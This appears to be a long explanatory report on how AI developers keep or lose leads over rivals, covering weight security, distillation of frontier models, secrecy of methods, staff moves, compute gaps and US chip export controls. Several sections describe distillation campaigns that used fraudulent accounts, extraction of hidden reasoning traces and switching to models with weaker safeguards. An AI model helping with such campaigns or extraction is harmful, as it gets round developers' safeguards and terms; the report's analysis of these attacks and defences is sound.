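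A rival that relies on released weights depends on other companies' business plans, which can change. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives several examples. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. The Chinese company Baidu had been committed to closed models but switched to open ones after DeepSeek published R1. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

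### How well developers guard their weights

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) define five levels of security by which attackers a developer could stop. The first level can stop amateurs, the third can stop organised criminals and most disloyal employees, and the fifth can stop the most capable states even when theft is their top priority. Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

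In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a state that made stealing the company's weights a top priority "would succeed" (quoted by Schneider and Mittelsteadt). In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection against criminals and corporate spies, but its policy still did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted the company. When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it repeated RAND's judgement about the fifth level.

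The best-known leak of an AI model began in February 2023, when Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them online. In early 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models in much the same way. Neither leak took a sophisticated thief, because both developers had already given copies to outsiders. The leaks are therefore little evidence of how safe weights are on a developer's own servers.

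### How distillation works

A rival without the weights can still learn from what the model writes. Distillation usually goes like this:

1. The rival collects questions or tasks in the skill it wants, such as fixing software.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them, if possible with its reasoning written out.
3. The rival discards poor answers. It can test a program by running it, and it can ask a model to grade answers that are harder to check.
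4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words.
5. Often the student then practises by reinforcement learning, which means trying new tasks and having an algorithm strengthen whatever led to success.

In step 4, the student's penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the teacher's next token. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over millions or billions of tokens, so the student writes more like the teacher.

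Distillation originally meant training on the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token it outputs. An outsider usually sees only that token, but someone who has the weights can see all the probabilities. A rival can therefore also distill a stolen or published model more effectively than one it can only query.

The rival needs to ask the model each question only once. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's models.

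DeepSeek showed how much a student model can learn by training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. In the table, AIME is a hard mathematics competition for American school pupils, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
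| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights in total, about 20 times as many as the largest student, yet the student's performance came fairly close. The student looks almost as big as R1 because R1 uses only some of its weights for each token. The smallest student still did well on MATH, but its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four choices.

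DeepSeek got better results from training a small model on R1's answers than from using extensive reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for a model of the same size trained on those answers.

### How much compute it saves

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. Epoch AI guessed that a follower using distillation could get very close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not with ten times less.

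The evidence on how much distillation saves is patchy. Without it, a developer would apparently need several times as much compute to match the Qwen students' scores on GPQA and hundreds of times as much to match them on MATH, which suggests that a single test is a poor guide to the savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, so distillation alone probably reduced the tokens needed by less than a factor of six. OpenAI's smaller models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from the company's larger ones, probably have several times fewer weights. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of head-to-head comparisons, though the smaller models do much worse on some tests.

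If distillation makes a follower's compute three to five times as effective, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 30–50% as much as the leader, which would be a large gain but still leave it behind.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns, bringing the number of Chinese companies involved since February to seven. The seventh, SenseTime, is not in the table because Anthropic gave no count for it.

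| Company | Exchanges with Claude, reported in February | Exchanges with Claude, reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

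The counts include exchanges that were not training examples. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

The US government took up the accusation in April and gave more detail on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of the data.

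China's Ministry of Commerce replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) added in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

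Large-scale distillation very probably took place. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers, and Chinese papers openly describe smaller distillation projects. The ministry called the allegations groundless but spent much of its reply defending the practice.

### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic said in February that the Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American models. All of these sources have a stake in the question. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, while people close to Chinese developers have reason to play down what those developers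 took.

The gain probably differs from company to company. DeepSeek's small Qwen student models needed about 4 billion tokens of training examples. If an exchange with Claude averages 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax's exchanges up to February contained at least 100 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's about 1.5 billion. Claude's answers could therefore have helped MiniMax a lot and DeepSeek only a little by then, although DeepSeek may have collected more from other American models.

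R1's reasoning ability is hard to attribute mostly to distillation. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, and DeepSeek got strong reasoning from an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone. The security agencies say DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and its V3 model, but their list of these models includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't be right for the original R1.

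New safeguards may soon provide a better test of whether distillation explains the catch-up. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by 90–99%. If distillation is the main reason for the catch-up, and other American developers achieve similar cuts, the gap should widen over the following months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November doesn't settle the question, because Moonshot could have collected its data before the safeguards took effect.

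### What students fail to learn

Early models trained on another model's outputs often copied its style better than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged these models about as good as ChatGPT, but closer tests showed almost no improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Epoch AI sees a milder version of this problem in OpenAI's small models, which are often worse at recalling facts. Developers can also distil to do well on particular benchmarks, which may be one reason open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones.

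Distillation seems to transfer reasoning more widely than facts. Anthropic found in experiments that it could improve a student model's abilities in biology and hacking even when the examples contained little about either. Anthropic also warns that the student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards.

Imitating another model's outputs is probably not enough to produce a model that reasons well in many different settings. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Epoch AI, argues that this takes large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a follower has to build practice tasks and supply the compute itself. The copied model can help with some of this work. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers used Claude to write practice tasks and to grade their own models' work during reinforcement learning.

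### Hiding the reasoning and withholding the model

Showing customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text makes distillation (training another model on its outputs) less effective, but does not prevent it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained student models on Claude Opus 4.8's outputs. A student model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a set of real software problems, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

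OpenAI has also made hidden reasoning harder to extract. In its internal tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei objects that paying customers need to see the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. Anthropic says that turning distillers away also cost it meaningful revenue.

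The reported successes call for some caution because a company can't count copying it doesn't detect. A distiller can also switch to another model. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A rival needs only one strong model to copy, so how much protection the other leading developers get depends largely on the least careful one.

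Withholding a model altogether is more effective while it lasts. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public. Its staff had Mythos Preview for about three and a half months before the public got a comparable Claude model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about as good, came out during that time, so withholding Mythos Preview may have kept distillers from using a model that good for only about two months.

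A developer that withholds its best model loses sales that could pay for the next one. Withholding the model doesn't protect its weights from theft, and it makes them more valuable to steal, because a thief would get a model that no customer can buy.

### Can a copier overtake?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). This would be roughly true of a developer that only imitated, because it would always have to wait for the next model to copy. But the wait can be short. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and the security agencies say Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3, which it announced only weeks after Fable 5 came out.

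A student can also do better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem 30% of the time. If a rival asks it the same problem ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. By keeping only the correct solutions, the rival gets training examples much better than the teacher's typical work. It can combine the strengths of several teachers in the same way, and then use reinforcement learning to improve the student further. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, the rival may not know which answers to keep.

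Distillation also leaves a follower less dependent on the leader than Soviet engineers were when they cloned IBM's computers. A student model doesn't have to remain compatible with its teacher, so its developer is free to change the design. Still, the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

Epoch AI thinks a follower could get past the frontier only through its own innovations, and doesn't expect followers with little compute to innovate faster than leaders. Leaders can run more experiments, pay researchers more, and learn from whatever followers publish. But a follower that has saved money by copying can spend more on new ideas, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out that one of these could be big enough to put the follower ahead.

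Copying may become less useful if AI does a larger share of AI research. A leader could then use its best model privately to develop the next one, while rivals distilling its outputs could learn only from the models it sold. Stealing the weights would let a rival use the private model for its own research, though a rival with fewer chips than the leader could run fewer copies.

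## How long can an AI developer keep its methods private?

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by distilling its outputs, but it learns much less about how the developer built the model. The developer's methods include the model's design, how the developer prepares the training data, and the many tricks that keep thousands of chips working on one training run. Rivals can learn these methods from papers or from people who change jobs, or work them out themselves once they hear that something is possible.

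### What rivals can do with the news

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. In a blind test, with results announced on 30 November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did far better than any other entry. DeepMind outlined the method in a half-hour conference talk but released no paper or code for more than seven months afterward.

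Minkyung Baek worked in the University of Washington laboratory that had come second. "It felt like I just lost my job," Baek said, as quoted in Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*. The laboratory set out to build something similar from the five main features mentioned in the talk. It had no published method to follow, so it tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the model, according to *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021).

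Baek and colleagues released their model, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021, between six and seven months after the AlphaFold 2 announcement. It beat every method except AlphaFold 2 on the 2020 test proteins. They thought limited hardware might explain some of the gap, because their computers didn't have enough memory to train on large proteins whole.

They got that far because they had not only the news but also an outline of the method and years of experience with the same problem. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baek said, according to GeekWire.

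OpenAI published most of the method behind GPT-3 as well as the result. In Rethink Priorities' summary, Cottier estimates that without the papers, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. According to Cottier, publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped rivals up more than donated compute or shared software did.

OpenAI revealed less about o1-preview in September 2024. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved with more training and more time to think, but it didn't publish the details of its training method.

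| Reasoning model | Developer | Announced | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

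Six companies had announced a reasoning model within six months of OpenAI's launch, though the early ones were previews. Some had a head start, since the press had been reporting on OpenAI's reasoning work since November 2023 and DeepSeek had published a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024. The dates in the table therefore probably understate how long the rivals worked. Even so, keeping its method secret protected OpenAI's lead for only a few months after the launch.

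### Papers that no longer appear

In the cases from 2020 to 2022 that Cottier studied, developers almost always published a model's design and training settings, though sometimes late. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers would publish less in future.

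Leading AI developers now disclose less about their methods. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data. In April 2025, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cited a Financial Times story that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and now required several approvals before publication. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, finds that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, amount of data or training time for several of the most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can still estimate how much compute was used in training.

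Developers of open-weight models are disclosing less too. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed training data accounted for more than 79% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, well below the previous year's average. The index also covers matters such as environmental impact, so it only loosely indicates how well companies guard their methods.

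Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside testers of their models could publish.

Several Chinese developers still publish detailed accounts of their training, so the leading developers can read about those methods while revealing much less about their own.

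### What staff take with them

People who leave one developer often join a direct competitor. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, cited in Fortune (2026). The people who left couldn't lawfully take DeepMind's files, but they could remember which approaches had failed. A rival that avoids a failed approach may save months.

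California courts generally won't enforce agreements not to join a competitor, so the law there does little to stop staff from moving to rivals. DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly paid some British staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Secrecy may itself drive people away. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have weakened one of its main attractions for people who care about research.

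Job moves explain less of how methods reach China. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and AI researcher, cites an analysis of DeepSeek R1's roughly 200 authors, which found that nearly all had studied at Chinese universities and almost half had studied only in China. Where they studied doesn't show where they later worked, but DeepSeek evidently didn't need a large group of researchers who had trained in America and returned.

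### The case that ideas cannot be held

Dotterrer argues that nobody can monopolise the ideas behind AI, because they spread through papers, open-weight models and the movement of researchers. The number of AI papers posted each year on the main preprint server grew from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. After DeepSeek released R1, other Chinese developers built on its methods and had competitive models within months. Dotterrer concludes that the advantage goes to whoever can put ideas to use fastest.

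Some of this evidence is out of date. Dotterrer's examples of openly published ideas include training from human feedback and the transformer, which is the basic design of most current language models. Both date from 2017, well before the leading American developers became more secretive about their methods. Dotterrer also writes that these developers still release detailed training methods, which conflicts with the AI Index's findings.

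Yet secrecy hasn't given the leading developers a large lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that they disclose less and that their models are "nearly indistinguishable". This supports Dotterrer's conclusion but not necessarily the explanation, since distillation and independent discovery could also keep models close even if no methods leaked.

Dotterrer says algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the compute a year later. If a leader kept all of those gains to itself for six months, a rival would need about 1.7 times (3^0.5) as much compute to match it. This is a rough upper limit, and the real figure should be smaller because rivals find many of the same improvements themselves.

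### How much skill and organisation matter

Dotterrer makes an exception for the skill of adapting a model to a particular job, which is tacit and varies between organisations. Training a large model also takes skill that papers don't fully convey, but a developer without it can partly compensate by spending more. Cottier estimated in 2022 that a developer with about $10 million for compute could replicate GPT-3 using about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. With about $2 million, it would need the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories.

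An experienced team wastes less compute. In one of Cottier's examples, an excellent team runs its chips at 50% of their theoretical speed and uses half of its compute for the final training run. A less experienced team manages 30% and uses only a fifth for the final run, because it needs more experiments and has more failed attempts. The excellent team therefore gets 25% (0.5 × 0.5) of its theoretical computing power into the final run, compared with 6% (0.3 × 0.2) for the less experienced team, which needs about four times as much compute to train the same model.

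A factor of four would be more likely to stop a university than to stop Google. Keeping code unpublished also seems to protect a leader mainly from weaker rivals. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published its training code in advance, it would have saved EleutherAI, a mostly volunteer research group, about two months on its own large model, and Meta about two weeks.

Even so, Meta later fell behind despite having one of the world's largest collections of AI chips and being able to read DeepSeek's account of R1. The Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 disappointed many developers, and it postponed the largest version, Behemoth. Within months it had reorganised its AI work and was offering some researchers at rival companies pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. Since Meta could already read published ideas for free, it evidently thought it was short of the right people.

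xAI shows how quickly a newcomer can buy that skill. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023 with a founding team that included people from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. In 2024 it built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in about four months. Grok 3 came out 19 months after the company's announcement and scored close to the best models on several benchmarks. With enough money and experienced staff, a new company could get near the frontier in under two years. It hasn't always stayed there, though.

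Google had plenty of skill and ideas, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had missed three release deadlines for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Three DeepMind engineers blamed Google for not prioritizing AI that writes code. They were only a few insiders, speaking during a period of internal conflict, but their explanation resembles Cottier's account that Google could have built GPT-3 earlier if it had seen how useful such a model would be.

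How a developer is organised affects whether it leads in AI, but rivals catch up much faster than they do in stealth aircraft. An AI developer can train and test a new model within months, so it finds its mistakes sooner than an aircraft maker does. It can also hire a rival's engineers, who can apply much of what they know straight away.

### How long a hoard of ideas lasts

Kokotajlo's model treats methods as a stock of ideas. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to hoard them or make them public. A project can use its own ideas and all the public ones. The more ideas it can use, the faster it discovers new ones. Kokotajlo later realized that the leader's hoard may keep growing while the lead it provides, measured in time, shrinks.

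A developer's lead in years is the number of ideas it keeps private divided by the number its follower gains each year. If it keeps 50 ideas private and the follower gains 100 a year, the lead is six months. If everyone moves ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 50 ideas give a lead of about 18 days.

The leader would also find new ideas while progress was speeding up. Suppose the follower gains only public ideas, at a rate that rises steadily from 100 to 1,000 a year over two years. It gains 1,100 ideas in that time. The leader gains the same 1,100, plus some that it finds itself and keeps secret.

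| Share of the leader's new ideas that are private | Private ideas added | Total hoard | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 18 days |
| 10% | 122 | 172 | 2 months |
| 30% | 471 | 521 | 6 months |
| 50% | 1,100 | 1,150 | 14 months |

Here the leader has to find almost 30% of its new ideas privately to keep the six-month lead it started with. That threshold depends on how long the speed-up takes. If it took six months instead of two years, a 30% share would leave a lead of only two months, because the leader would have less time to accumulate private ideas.

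Leaks would shrink the hoard, but Kokotajlo expects them to speed up much less than research does, since people would still change jobs and spy at a human pace. Suppose every private idea leaks after six months. A leader that finds 50 private ideas a year then has a hoard of 25, and a follower that gains 100 ideas a year would need three months to match it. If both rates rise tenfold, the hoard grows to 250 and the follower still needs three months. So a lead can survive faster progress if leaks don't speed up and the leader's private research keeps pace with everyone else's.

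Paul Christiano objected that projects also use one another's private innovations by trading for them. A project that refuses to trade would lose revenue and access to these innovations, and might progress more slowly than rivals that sell. Kokotajlo replied that a leading project could fund itself with investors' money for several years. A developer can also sell access to a model without revealing how it works, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although customers can then try to distil it.

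### When a laboratory's own AI does the research

A model that only its developer's staff can use could increase the share of new ideas that stay private. Suppose a leader gains 90 ideas a year from public sources and finds 10 privately, so that 10% of its new ideas are private. To raise that share to 30%, it would need to find about 39 privately, almost four times as many. If AI also doubled the flow of public ideas to 180, the leader would need about 77. If other developers published less and the public flow halved to 45, it would need only about 19. The lead depends on how much more AI speeds up the leader's research than everyone else's.

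AI is also changing research outside the leading laboratories. The *AI Index Report* describes a shift in science from using AI to speed up individual steps to attempting to replace entire workflows with it. If publicly available models can run these workflows well, they will add to the public ideas that followers can use.

In 2026 the leading developers had stronger models in-house than they sold, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos Preview. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to report fears at both companies that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on that report, says the debate includes whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so for safety would also give its researchers a tool that rivals could not buy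 or distil. Some in the debate question whether to train such models at all, and not training them would give followers time to catch up.

A rival could easily pay for one research run with such a model, but it couldn't get the model. Parekh estimates that a 36-hour run uses about 31 million tokens, which would cost $1,250 at the highest list prices. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell how much the model speeds up a laboratory's research, because the company keeps the model and most of its results private.

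Using AI models as researchers would also change how methods leak. A model can't leave for a competitor, and a laboratory that relies on thousands of copies of one may need fewer people who know its methods. But the copies' notes, code and results are files, so a thief could take knowledge that would otherwise have been in people's heads. A rival's models could also start searching for an improvement as soon as the rival heard that it existed, much as Baek's laboratory did after the AlphaFold talk.

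Keeping methods private for a few months would matter much more if research were faster. Better algorithms now cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. If they improved ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years does now. A follower that missed all of it would need 3^5, or 243, times as much compute as the leader to get the same result.

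## Does the need for computing power lengthen AI leads?

A follower that lacks the leader's best methods can still match its models by using more compute, but most followers have much less compute than the leader. Developers use compute for experiments, for the final training run that produces a model, and for running finished models, and a shortage affects each use differently.

Experiments take up most research compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to be sure a method works before they commit to a long training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

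A follower can skip some experiments by learning from the leader what works. OpenAI's final runs cost about $480 million, out of about $5 billion spent on research compute. If a follower matched those runs and they took 23% of its research compute, as at MiniMax, it would spend about $2.1 billion in total. At Z.ai's share, it would spend $3.9 billion. Three companies are weak evidence, but they suggest that followers still need to run many experiments of their own.

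Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power slows the search for new AI methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines which past innovations developers could still have found under various limits on compute. It concludes that export controls on AI hardware are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. Epoch AI points out that developers often need a lot of compute to check whether a method still works at large scale. Both could be right, since a laboratory with little compute may find a good idea but be unable to confirm that it works at that scale.

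A developer short of compute for the final training run must train a smaller model or wait longer. If it lacks compute for running models, it can serve fewer customers and has less money for the next batch of chips. Its research also slows, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks and because developers increasingly use their own models as researchers.

### How large the gap is

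Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025.

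Figures for Chinese developers are harder to find. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, cites minutes of an investor meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently said the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified a transcript that circulated online. But Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a later fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments, so those reports probably have some basis.

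| What is compared | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on research compute | OpenAI, $5 billion (2024) | Z.ai, $216 million (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 23 |
| Spending on research compute | OpenAI, $5 billion (2024) | MiniMax, $141 million (year to September 2025) | 35 |
| Compute available, in H100-equivalents | OpenAI, 1.74 million (December 2025) | DeepSeek, about 20,000 (mid-2026, unconfirmed) | 87 |
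| A very large data centre | SpaceX's Colossus 2 | Huawei's site at Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents | 14 |
| National share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Geopolitics of AI*. The national ratio is by far the smallest, partly because China's chips are spread over more developers. In The Low Down's translated *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang complains that China has far too many companies building such models, while the United States has "maybe three". Large firms such as Alibaba also have more compute than start-ups like MiniMax. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable round figure for the gap between leading developers, but some Chinese developers face a much larger gap.

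### Why matching an old model gets cheaper

OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $12 million, though it could have been from $5 million to $33 million. When Meta replicated the model in 2022, its final run cost about $1.7 million. The total cost, including experiments and failed attempts, was about $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta.

Most of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work and cost about the same to rent. Training a smaller model on more text would also have cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds, but DeepMind didn't publish evidence for this until March 2022, too late for Meta's run.

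The cost of the final run fell sevenfold in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year. But a follower that waits for an old model to become cheap doesn't catch up with the frontier, because the leader is spending more in the meantime. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, and it has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### Turning a compute gap into a lag

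Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer does, adjusted for how efficiently its methods use it. Suppose the leader has G times as much as the follower, and the follower's grows g-fold each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = G. So:

lag in years = ln(G) / ln(g)

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A rival with a tenfold gap in effective compute is then ln(10)/ln(12) years behind the leader, or about 11 months. If the rival narrows the gap to 3.3-fold by distilling the leader's models, the lag falls to about six months. That narrowing is in line with Epoch AI's guess that distillation is equivalent to having several times as much compute.

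Fourfold growth in computing power matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025, but it may be too fast for a follower. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The threefold gain from better methods is Dotterrer's figure and is best treated as an assumption. The table shows the lag in months under different growth rates, including the extreme case of a follower that gets no more compute.

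| Gap in effective compute | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| 20 | 14 | 18 | 33 |

Measured gaps of three to ten months fit the top row best, so they are about what we would expect if Chinese developers had a tenth of the compute and made up part of the difference by copying. According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind with about a twentieth of the leaders' compute. The formula gives 14 to 18 months for a compute gap of that size, though the match could be luck.

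The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both sides divide their compute in the same way, and that the follower gets better methods as soon as the leader does. If the follower gets them six months late, the lag is about three months longer. Training time also sets a practical minimum for the lag. Epoch AI notes that even a follower that instantly understood a new model would need to train its own, which might take three months.

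Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the compute gap adds only three or four months in the first two columns. Taking away half of a rival's chips once therefore delays the rival only briefly if its supply then grows as fast as before. Slowing that growth delays it more. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, the compute gap widens 1.6-fold a year, which adds over two months to the backward-looking gap every year. The clock-time lead is even longer because it depends on the follower's slower growth.

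### US controls on AI chips

The United States has tried since 2022 to limit how much AI compute China can get. The dates below come mainly from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
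| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and covers more chips. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20. |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip. |
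| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. |

The AI Diffusion Rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The November 2026 rule formally removed that control.

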